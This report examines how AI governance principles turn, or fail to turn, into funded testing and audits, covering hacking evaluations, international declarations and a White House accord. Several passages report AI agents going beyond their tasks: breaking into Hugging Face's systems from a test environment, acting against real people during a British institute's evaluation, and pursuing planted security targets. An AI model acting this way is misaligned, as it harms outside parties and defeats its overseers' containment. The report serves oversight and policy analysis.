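# From AI governance principles to funded evaluation and auditing

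## What separates a principle from a tested and audited system

AI governance consists of the laws, institutions, company policies and technical practices meant to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Since 2018 its most visible products have been statements of principle from bodies such as the European Union, UNESCO, the G20 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy states. These texts overlap a good deal. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) coded six of the main ones by hand, including the EU's binding AI Act, and found 75 distinct concepts, 18 of which appeared in every text. It also found a persistent gap between the values and their practical application, and recommends technical standards, benchmarks and metrology, the science of measurement, to close it.

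Evaluation and auditing are ways to check whether principles are followed in practice. An evaluator tests an AI system, while an auditor checks from outside whether a developer has done what it should. Both need a precise requirement, access to the system, money, and someone with the power to act on a bad result. Declarations of principles seldom provide any of these.

### Terms

A principle is a broad statement of what AI should be, such as safe or accountable, with no test, duty or budget attached. A commitment is a promise by a named government or company to do something specific, such as test every new model for hacking ability before release, whether or not any law enforces it. A standard is a written requirement precise enough that two assessors could check the same system against it and compare their results. Officials often use "standard" more loosely. For example, the OECD calls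 its Recommendation on AI "the first intergovernmental standard on AI", although it consists of five principles and five pieces of advice on national policy.

An evaluation tests what an AI model or system can do or tends to do. In an audit, which is wider, an outside party checks a developer's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria, using evidence that need not be public. The criteria have to come first. In ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that laboratories and certifiers share across industries, an auditor gathers evidence only after someone has specified the requirements. A good evaluation can therefore stand on its own as research even if no one has set a requirement, but an auditor needs one to report findings against.

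Assurance is the justified confidence that an evaluation or audit gives to people who cannot check for themselves. It comes in degrees and carries no legal guarantee by itself. Accreditation is a supervising body's formal recognition that an auditor is competent and independent. It does not apply to the AI system being audited.

Who does the checking also matters. A developer that tests its own model carries out a first-party check, and a customer that tests a model before buying it carries out a second-party check. A third party is neither the developer nor its customer. ISO/IEC count even an outside consultant as first-party if the consultant works under the developer's control. They also count regulators who act for consumers as second parties, but most writers on AI no longer do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), for example, treats government testers in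 Britain and the United States as third parties. The paper covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their time, and sets the cutoff at one year behind the best.

### One principle in eight steps

Almost every declaration states that AI should be robust and safe. Point 1.4 of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is typical in stating that AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle", so that they work properly and pose no unreasonable risk in normal use, foreseeable misuse or other adverse conditions. According to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, 47 jurisdictions endorse the principles. A criminal using an AI model to break into a hospital's network is clearly foreseeable misuse, so the principle applies. But it doesn't indicate how to check whether a given model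 complies.

Suppose a company sells access to a model online, and the model must not help an attacker break into computer networks. A complete chain from principle to budget could look like this (the numbers are only illustrative):

| Step | The network-intrusion case |
|---|---|
| Principle | AI should be robust, secure and safe. |
| Specific claim | The public service will not enable an untrained person to break into a protected company network. |
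| Measurable criterion | The number of untrained people who take over a simulated company network with the service's help. |
| Test | Thirty programmers with no hacking experience each try for forty hours, with all the service's safeguards switched on. |
| Pass threshold | At most one of the thirty succeeds. |
| Independent check | An accredited outside body runs the test and keeps the full logs. |
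| Consequence of failure | The company may not release the model until it passes a repeat. |
| Budget and payer | A named ministry pays a fixed sum for each release and for a new test after each major change. |

The closest real case is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI, a government institute and a private testing company all measured its hacking ability, and their results show fairly well what goes wrong when a step is missing.

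The principle sets the purpose of the testing. Without it, testers have no reason to study break-ins ahead of anything else, and they may well choose whatever is easiest to score. The specific claim gives the auditor something to confirm or refute. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company can make a claim so trivial that confirming it is nearly worthless, such as "we thought about safety before deploying this system". OpenAI went much further in *Path to Astra* (2026), stating that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and naming two dangers they must cover: malicious people using the model for attacks, and the model taking harmful actions that nobody authorised. Two competent assessors could still disagree about what counts as "sufficiently" minimizing the risk.

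That is why the chain needs a measurable criterion. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a state body that tests advanced models, built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the developer Anthropic, completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and got through 22 steps on average. The model therefore scores 30% if the criterion is full takeovers and 69% if it is steps completed. Both figures are correct, so a company that may choose the criterion after the test can pick the one that suits it.

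Astra's hacking results similarly depend on the test. It took over AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing company Irregular, reports on a different task, finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra succeeded on 63% of the challenges that Irregular had graded easy, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. Its higher score on hard challenges than on medium ones suggests that human ideas of difficulty fit the model badly.

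A test provides evidence beyond the developer's expectation, but its conditions determine which claims that evidence bears on. The hardest network used by the AI Security Institute (AISI) is Zero Energy, which AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes as a company network whose design had gone through a security review and whose builders had not deliberately planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra, the later of the two models, broke into it in all 12 attempts, the quickest taking 5 hours 18 minutes. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol never did. These results show impressive ability, but AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that performance in public use will differ for that reason. AISI researchers give the same warning in their abstract, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra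 Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The test therefore provides little evidence about the claim in the table, which concerns a service with its safeguards on.

OpenAI's own figures come nearer to that claim. Its staff tested Astra with a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Path to Astra* gives no pass mark for this test, so readers have to judge the result for themselves. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker with twenty attempts would get through at least once with probability 1 − 0.915²⁰, or about 83%. The true figure could be far lower, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI has further defences,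 including automatic filters and account monitoring. Only a pass mark set beforehand would settle whether 91.5% counts as success or failure.

By contrast, OpenAI did write down a threshold for dangerous ability in advance. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also does so if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish when given only a broad goal. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and by September the company had concluded that it had. The threshold is in words, and "many" is open to argument, but OpenAI was still able to apply it.

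The next step is an independent check. AISI and Irregular provided one for Astra's ability. OpenAI used both external and internal testers on the safeguards, but the company itself concluded that they were sufficient. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group that oversees the company's rules consists of OpenAI leaders. Even an honest developer may have an interest in finding its safeguards sufficient. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on companies' internal safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule.

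Accreditation exists because outside evaluators also need to be checked. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI agents in one of its own hacking evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. AISI paused its riskiest evaluations. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists the changes it made before resuming most of its work: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring of tests, and a reassessment of how staff design tests.

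A bad test result only provides information unless consequences are attached to it, as they are in OpenAI's framework. The company does not release a model at the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and at the "Critical" level it also requires adequate safeguards during development. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and at first limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. A company that loses business through its own precautions has a reason to relax them, and OpenAI itself wrote the rule, judged the evidence and chose the response.

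Finally, testing needs funding. Computing costs vary widely. Thesis9 puts the quickest Zero Energy run at about $50, while ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives costs of roughly $17,000 to $50,000 for each setting on a benchmark of unfamiliar games. Neither figure includes the cost of the specialists who design a test and interpret the results. AISI is part of a British government department, so the public pays for Zero Energy. Testing also has to continue after release, since a change to a filter or a new tool can make an audit's findings misleading within days or weeks. If no one has agreed to pay for repeat tests, the public ends up relying on results from before the system changed.

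### Model, product and company

Much confusion about AI testing comes from mixing up the model, the product and the company. The model is the trained network, which AISI examined when it switched the safeguards off. The product is the model together with everything around it, such as instructions, filters, user accounts, monitoring and the tools it may operate. The company builds both, and decides who may use unreleased models, how well to guard the files that contain them, and whether a worried employee can delay a launch.

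A result for one part, such as a model or a product, does not carry over to the others. A model with alarming abilities can do little harm inside a product with strong controls, while a model that refuses harmful requests in a plain chat may contribute to harm once a customer's software links dozens of its actions together. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging the whole from one part. An auditor could give a company's best-known product a fair and favourable report while the company runs a riskier model elsewhere, or keeps the model's files on a badly protected server where thieves could copy them.

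OpenAI had an accident of this kind in 2026, when AI agents working through ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. No customer had asked for an attack. OpenAI later ran tests that led it to believe the safeguards then on its public products would have prevented the incident. If so, a tester could have examined the public product and correctly passed it, even though the danger was in the company's own test environment.

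Testing only the model would have helped more, but not enough. In later trials that imitated ExploitGym, OpenAI staff planted tempting security targets around the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went after them in 56% of the trials, and Astra never did. Such trials can reveal a bad tendency, but whether an agent with that tendency can reach another company's computers depends on how the developer has isolated its test environment and who is monitoring it. OpenAI evidently saw the problem there too, because it paused some of its training for two weeks to improve isolation, network controls and monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra lists stricter isolation among its current measures, along with an alignment test that a model must pass before staff may use it internally. An auditor would have to inspect these measures for outsiders to know whether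 they work.

### Who should supply the missing steps

There are five main views on how AI should be tested. The first is that AI companies should make public commitments, test their own models and act on the results. The second is that governments should test the most capable models at public expense, through state-backed safety institutes. The third is that independent private firms should audit the models, with a public body to accredit and supervise the firms. The fourth is that each use of AI, such as medicine, hiring or banking, should have its own standards and tests. The fifth is that countries should either set up a common testing body or share and accept one another's results.

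## Why international agreements on AI have stopped at principles

All five views address the same steps, which governments have left out of nearly every international AI text they have agreed since 2019. The table lists the main texts in order.

| Text | Who agreed | What they agreed to | Test, checker or money |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation on AI (2019) | 38 member states, eight other countries and the EU | Best efforts to follow its principles | None |
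| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) | 193 states | Voluntary steps through national law or policy | Impact assessments that each state designs; no pass mark, outside checker or fund |
| G7 code of conduct (2023) | The G7 governments, for companies to adopt | Voluntary actions by AI developers | Internal and external testing, with no set tests or pass marks; no fund |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 countries and the EU | Cooperation on shared risks | No set test; Britain commissioned a scientific report alongside it |
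| Seoul declaration and ministerial statement (2024) | Ten countries and the EU; 27 countries and the EU | Cooperation, and work on thresholds for severe risk | No finished threshold |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | 18 countries and the EU signed; none had ratified by March 2026 | Duties that bind states once the treaty is in force | Testing "where appropriate"; each state names its own overseer; no joint inspectors |
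| Paris statement (2025) | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Shared priorities | None |
| New Delhi Declaration (2026) | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Support for voluntary projects | A shared collection of tools and benchmarks that nobody has to use |
| UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | The UN General Assembly | A yearly scientific report and a yearly meeting | No testing or inspection; existing UN resources and donations |

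### What governments signed

Lawyers call most of these texts soft law because governments agree to them without taking on a duty that a court could enforce. The OECD's Recommendation, which ministers adopted in 2019, set the pattern, and the G20, a forum of large economies, based its own AI principles on it. Golpayegani and colleagues explain that a government adhering to the Recommendation makes a political commitment to do its best to carry it out. Neither the government nor the companies in its territory take on a legal obligation. In 2021, UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a text that covers far more countries on much the same terms. Its member states apply the text voluntarily, and companies receive only "ethical guidance".

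In October 2023, the G7 governments issued a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. The governments asked developers to have both their own staff and independent outsiders test their systems. That is closer to a usable requirement than anything in the OECD principles, but the G7 let each company choose its tests and set no penalty for ignoring the code. Companies that take part describe their practices in a public reporting framework, which the G7 updated in May 2026. A month later, the G7 leaders met at Évian in France and had a working lunch with technology executives. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima process.

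Britain had meanwhile started a separate series of summits, beginning at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The signatories, including the United States and China, agreed to study shared risks and stated that developers of the most capable models have a particular responsibility to test them. In Seoul in May 2024, ministers went a little further. They said they would work on thresholds at which a model's risks become severe, and planned to discuss proposals before the next summit. Such a threshold would have supplied one of the missing steps.

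Governments adopted no such threshold at Paris in February 2025. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has an opening note that limits it to civilian uses. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) describes its subjects as "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, wider access to the technology and the dangers of market concentration. EU officials classed the statement as non-binding, and the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that every member state had approved it by 6 February, four days before the summit opened.

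The February 2026 summit in New Delhi drew the most signatures of the four. The official text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), contains the word "voluntary" ten times. The signatories mostly "take note of" projects, such as a charter on access to AI resources and a network of scientific institutions, without promising to support them. One of the text's seven passages, a short one, concerns security and trust.

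Only the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has written a treaty, the Framework Convention on AI. It opened for signature in September 2024 and needs five ratifications to take effect, but Golpayegani and colleagues found none as of March 2026. Its members would have to assess the risks of AI systems, but would have to require testing only where they thought it appropriate. They could also choose whether to apply the treaty's obligations to private companies or deal with them by other means. Although the convention would be legally binding, unlike the G7's more practical code, two assessors could easily interpret its duties differently.

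### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The newest arrangement is the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Member states adopted the resolution without a vote.

The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They summarise existing research in one report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They have no mandate to test models or demand data from companies. The Dialogue meets for at most two days a year, and its two co-chairs then write a summary, which governments do not negotiate. The UN provides staff "within existing resources", and states, companies and foundations may donate if they disclose the donations publicly.

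The Panel can't compel anyone, so its main asset is its independence, which governments argued over from the beginning. CFR, an American think tank, reports that developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the Panel and more say in nominations. Speed is a further difficulty, because the Panel must report annually. The UN's climate panel takes six or seven years over each assessment, which leaves time for outside experts to review several drafts. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue that the AI panel's first report doesn't establish how the panel secures its independence.

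The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Beforehand, ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, quoted the Estonian co-chair Rein Tammsaar as hoping for "AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the city where states signed the UN Charter in 1945. The result was more modest. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four points on which the co-chairs saw agreement emerging, none of which requires a government to change what it does: AI holds promise if people weigh its risks, large gaps in computing power and skills persist, human rights and children need protection, and no government or company can govern AI alone.

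### The same words with different meanings

Golpayegani and colleagues systematically examined the wording of 13 such documents, issued between 2018 and August 2025, eight of them by EU bodies. They coded six by hand and analysed all 13 with BERTopic, a program that groups sentences of similar meaning. Two team members then labelled the groups. Together, the two methods gave 157 concepts, which the team sorted into ten themes.

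The program found 100 topics in the EU documents and 58 in the others, with 26 in common. The two sets also diverged over time. EU documents first focused on ethics and trust, then on compliance, risk classes and enforcement after the AI Act. The other documents continued to focus on cooperation, inclusion and sustainable development. Terms such as "trustworthy" and "human-centric" appear across the corpus, but the researchers describe a pattern of "same terminology, different values", in which institutions attach different values to these terms.

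That conclusion is plausible, but it rests more on the team's interpretation than on the counts. One legal researcher did all the coding by hand, and the paper is inconsistent about which six documents were coded. Its text includes a UN report, but its results table has the Council of Europe convention instead. The counts record whether a concept appears, not how strictly it must be followed. The AI Act has the most concepts (59) and the convention has the fewest (30), although they are the only two of the six written to be legally binding.

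### Paris and New Delhi as test cases

When every government has to agree to a text, the drafters tend to keep only what no government opposes. Ambiguous words help, because each government can read its own policy into them. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris text but signed the New Delhi text a year later, so comparing the two offers a rough check of this explanation.

The UK and the US objected to the Paris declaration for opposite reasons. Baroness Twycross, a British minister, wrote to a member of the House of Lords that the government agreed with much of the declaration but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on national security (Twycross, 2025). ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reports that the US vice president, JD Vance, warned delegates that over-regulation could hold the industry back. A draft detailed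 enough to satisfy the UK would probably have looked even more like regulation to the US.

Both governments signed the New Delhi declaration, as did China and Russia. Its security passage refers to "industry-led voluntary measures" and to policy frameworks "that enable innovation", which fits Vance's position well. Fortune (2026) called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". The draft in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated 10 February, is almost word for word the final text, so officials had settled on voluntary wording before the summit began.

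The United States signed once there was less to agree to, which supports the consensus explanation, but the British case doesn't fit. The New Delhi text still lacks the practical detail that Britain found missing at Paris, and it covers national security only through general remarks about secure AI. If those were the real objections in 2025, Britain should have refused again. At the time, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Britain may have wanted to stay close to Washington on both occasions, but the minister didn't give that reason in the letter.

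The number of signatories can't fully explain why these agreements are voluntary. The G7's code is voluntary even though the group has only seven member countries, most of them close allies, while the EU passed a binding law with 27 member states. An important difference is that the EU can adopt a law by majority vote and enforce it in court, whereas a summit host must get each signature separately and cannot enforce the agreement.

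### Companies, rivals and the problem of checking

Another explanation is that governments sign the agreements but companies control the models. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) supports this, finding that companies in the United States and China develop almost all leading general-purpose models. Most of the 193 states behind the UNESCO Recommendation have no such company to regulate, so a promise from them about frontier testing would require little of them and have little effect.

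But governments can pass duties on to companies. The AI Act binds companies directly, including foreign ones whose systems affect people in the EU. The G7 code also addresses developers, but compliance is voluntary. Whether a text names states or companies therefore matters less than whether a government with power over the developers is willing to use that power.

The UN panel cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. Either government may fear restraining its own developers while the other's carry on. At the Paris AI summit in 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said that partnering with cheap technology from authoritarian states "means chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", in a speech that the German broadcaster DW linked to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. With relations like these, the two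 governments seem unlikely to accept a rule that each would have to trust the other to follow.

The treatment of military AI also fits this explanation. A June 2025 draft of the UN resolution, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), mentioned the "non-military domain" only in describing an earlier agreement. The July 2025 draft applied the limit to the Panel and the Dialogue, and it stayed in the final resolution. As a result, the Panel leaves out autonomous weapons and the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse. States thus took military AI, the subject on which they have most reason to distrust one another, off the agenda before the work started.

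Rivalry is only part of the explanation. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order under which developers may give the US government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or approval. Tanner and colleagues note that it doesn't mention testing directly, or specify what officials should do with the access beyond deciding whether a model falls under the order. The US government could have required tests of every model sold in the United States, including Chinese ones, without China's agreement. The administration seems to dislike such requirements regardless of what China does, and would probably resist an international version even if China accepted it.

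Compliance is also hard to verify. The UN panel calls evaluation "critically underdeveloped" and finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. It adds that nobody has turned "human oversight", a phrase in many of these texts, into a measurable requirement. These gaps would make it hard for negotiators to set a sound international pass mark.

Governments could still have written simpler duties, such as requiring companies to publish their test results or give outside testers access. Anyone can check whether results have been published, and testers know whether they were given access. Technical uncertainty is a good reason to leave out a number, but a poor reason to make even publishing a report optional. Governments put no such duty into the New Delhi draft, so measurement difficulties can't have forced them to remove one.

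### What governments want and what they fund

Many governments don't regard testing frontier models as their most urgent problem. Before the Geneva Dialogue, UN officials collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with computing power, skills and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. The submissions were voluntary, so they aren't a representative sample, but the result matches the New Delhi text, which is mostly about access, skills, science and growth.

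This order of priorities is reasonable for a country with no frontier developer and little computing power, and it needn't conflict with testing. The UN panel says that closing the gaps will require sustained investment in countries' ability to "shape, evaluate and deploy AI". A health ministry that can test a diagnostic tool in its own languages, for example, gains both capacity and safety. The South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement from an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asks for commitments with financing and measurable progress. Such commitments would be a bigger change than another text on safety, because richer governments would have to pay for them.

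The international AI summits have no inspectors, and each new host can change the agenda, as France did when it moved the emphasis from severe risks to inclusion and sustainability. The UN's two AI bodies depend on existing budgets and donations. This lack of staff and money explains why nobody follows up on the declarations, but it doesn't explain well why governments limited them to principles, because the same governments decide what the forums may do and spend. Some researchers and officials have proposed an international testing body or a treaty, but either would need the consent of those governments.

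Officials are well aware of the complaint that agreements stop at principles, and the call to go further has itself become one of the principles. The ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists ten "pillars" from an earlier meeting in Geneva. The first is headed "From Principles to Practice", and the eighth describes audit protocols as foundational. Neither pillar assigns anyone a task or specifies an amount of funding. A year later, the United Nations (2026) announced the Global Dialogue as "moving from principles to practice".

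Two of the six explanations fit the record best: the United States is unwilling to accept binding duties, and most other governments have different priorities. Because agreements need consensus, governments then use vague wording to accommodate these differences. The difficulty of verification and the lack of inspectors would matter more if governments had tried and failed to agree on a checkable duty, but the summit texts show little sign that they tried.

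### What the principles have achieved

Defenders of soft law don't usually claim that a declaration is enough. At an event recorded by the Global Network Initiative, which promotes human rights in the technology industry, the moderator argued that norms, standards and meetings can give direction "while regulation follows". On this view, vague declarations are useful early on, when a precise rule might soon be wrong and governments still need a common language. The argument depends on whether regulation does follow.

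In some places, principles have shaped law. The drafters of both the AI Act and the Council of Europe convention defined an AI system in terms close to the OECD's, which gives lawyers in different countries a similar starting point. In the EU, an expert group's ethics guidelines of 2019 preceded the AI Act of 2024. Golpayegani and colleagues trace how the vocabulary changed between the two, and found that accountability, a core principle for the expert group, is less prominent in the later EU texts. The EU was well placed to move from principles to law because the European Commission, which set up the expert group, also had the power to propose the law. Most other bodies that issue principles have no such power.

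The Bletchley summit has a better claim to influence abroad. It led to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence on advanced AI chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and first published in full in January 2025. Tanner and colleagues summarise a closed discussion among officials and experts in July 2026, at which participants said that the report's main categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) now appear in Chinese AI law, and that California's rules on reporting AI incidents draw on the report. These remarks are anonymous and would need checking against the laws themselves. If they are right, an American state and the Chinese government have both used a product of the same summit. But that product was research that one government had commissioned from a named chair, so unlike the declarations, it already had someone responsible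 for the work and someone to support it.

Elsewhere there is little sign that regulation has followed. The UN AI Advisory Body, an expert group that preceded the Panel, had found that compliance "often rests on voluntarism". In 2026 the Panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes, and concluded that they rarely measure real-world effects. Some have no means of measurement, and others record only inputs, such as money spent or training courses held. Few people have checked what happened after governments signed, so the defence of soft law is hard to confirm or refute. The Panel plans a separate brief on the question.

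The principles have also kept rival countries in the same talks. The United States and China both signed at Bletchley and New Delhi, and American officials attended the Geneva Dialogue, although the United States sent a White House adviser and no minister. Yet the two countries are also building separate groups. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and expects to host in Shanghai. Participants in the July discussion noted that no Western country had joined. A few weeks earlier, Pax Silica, an American initiative on the supply of chips and minerals, had grown to 24 signatories. The same participants doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on something narrow, such as responding to incidents caused by models that anyone can download.

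## The case for voluntary commitments by the companies

In 2026 the United States government asked AI developers several times for voluntary commitments instead of binding them by law. Supporters of this approach, including the Trump administration and the six companies that signed an accord at the White House in September, think developers should make public commitments, test their own models and act on what they find, while the government helps without requiring licenses. They argue that AI changes faster than legislators can write rules, that the companies know their own models best, that voluntary commitments can start sooner, and that heavy rules could let China overtake America.

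### How strong the arguments are

Hacking tests show how quickly models are changing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into Zero Energy, the British institute's hardest simulated network, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every attempt. A pass mark that Congress had fixed with the older model in mind would already be useless. But legislators could instead require companies to test their models and publish the results, and let an agency choose the tests and replace them as models improve. The pace of change is therefore a strong argument against putting technical detail in a statute, but a much weaker one against a legal duty to test.

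The companies' expertise is a better argument. A developer can watch a model throughout its training, knows what each safeguard is meant to stop, and employs the people who can fix it. The UN's scientific panel found that most governments can do none of this. Expertise is a reason for developers to run tests, but not for them to make the final judgment on the results. The six companies accepted this in September when they agreed to let outsiders check their controls.

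Voluntary arrangements start sooner. The EU took five years to get from its expert group's ethics guidelines to the AI Act, whereas the first deadlines under the White House accord fall 93 days after the signing. This comparison slightly overstates the accord's advantage, because the EU ended up with duties it can enforce in court, while the American companies have promised only to form an internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap by those first deadlines.

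Fear of losing ground to China strongly influenced President Trump. In May 2026 he called off the signing of an executive order on AI security, explaining that the United States was ahead and that nothing should "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026). Whether testing would lose the United States that lead depends on how long the testing takes and which developers it covers. OpenAI delayed Astra's release voluntarily, and an American testing rule could cover Chinese models too. A few weeks of testing would matter most if Chinese developers were only a few weeks behind.

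### The June order and the August framework

On 2 June, Trump signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026). Under the order, officials use classified tests to measure how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency, the American electronic intelligence service, then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", whom the two sides choose together. The aim is to let operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies, find and fix weaknesses in their systems before attackers get similar tools.

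This is closer to a head start for defenders than to a safety test. Officials do not issue a pass or fail result, and the order gives them no power to block a release. The classified tests cover hacking but not biological weapons or models that act without authorisation. The order provides no new money for testing.

Companies still cared about the terms of access, even though any company may refuse it. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, the May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials wanted 14. One explanation is that the companies expected refusal to be difficult in practice.

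The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, notes that in June the administration also applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. That was a far heavier intervention than a month of testing, and it weakens the claim that a voluntary system spares companies from government interference. A developer that fears such a measure may hand over its model even when officials only request it, and without a written rule it can't know in advance what will satisfy them.

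Officials had 60 days to work out the details of the early-access scheme, and reportedly finished in early August. The Center says the administration declined to publish the result. It describes the covered models as highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed today's most advanced ones, which is broader than the hacking threshold in the June order. Without the text, outsiders can't tell how officials decide which models are covered, what a participating company has agreed to do, or whether the company has done it.

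There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. Published hacking tasks could help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well on them. But those reasons don't apply to the rules of the scheme, such as how long access lasts, which agencies receive it and what happens if they find something alarming. The government could publish all of those rules without revealing any test questions.

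Some campaigners for stricter rules nevertheless welcomed the order. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, called it "an important step in the right direction" in *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026), but added that voluntary frameworks were not enough.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The June scheme starts when a developer prepares to share a model, but a model can do harm before then. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems from OpenAI's own test environment, where a government tester reviewing a model before release would have had no reason to look.

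Supporters of voluntary commitments can point out that OpenAI paused training and tightened its isolation, which a company can do at once when it controls its own computers. However, OpenAI also decided for itself how long to pause and which repairs were enough. Hugging Face had not agreed to any of the risk, and it had no say under OpenAI's internal rules.

Other developers had similar accidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems from test environments, and that Meta also disclosed a testing incident. So half of the companies that signed the September accord had reported a model going beyond its test environment. These incidents show that someone needs to check how a company contains its models during development, well before there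 is a product to inspect. Moving the tests to a government laboratory wouldn't remove the danger, since agents in one of the British institute's own evaluations also acted against real people.

### The accord of 29 September

The accord was the companies' main answer. Trump and six technology executives signed it on 29 September 2026, at a White House meeting that followed warnings from technology leaders about the pace of AI development. The executives represented Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, for which Elon Musk signed. The December commitments list SpaceX in place of xAI. Microsoft, Amazon and Chinese developers did not sign the accord.

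The document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is just the president's preferred term for AI. The accord is two pages long, including a page for signatures.

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the text. It starts from the premise that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and sets out four layers of controls and audits. The signatories gave no dates in September. They added some on 3 December, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them from a White House statement.

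| What each company promises | Steps with a date | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | A roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | The full list of dangers to monitor, and how good the controls must be |
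| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix any problems | Team in place by 31 December 2026 | The team's size, and its power to delay a launch |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | What the auditor may see, when it must finish and who reads its findings |
| An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and ensures repairs | A committee meeting to review compliance, which companies "aim" to hold by 31 January 2027 | What the committee must do if a problem persists |

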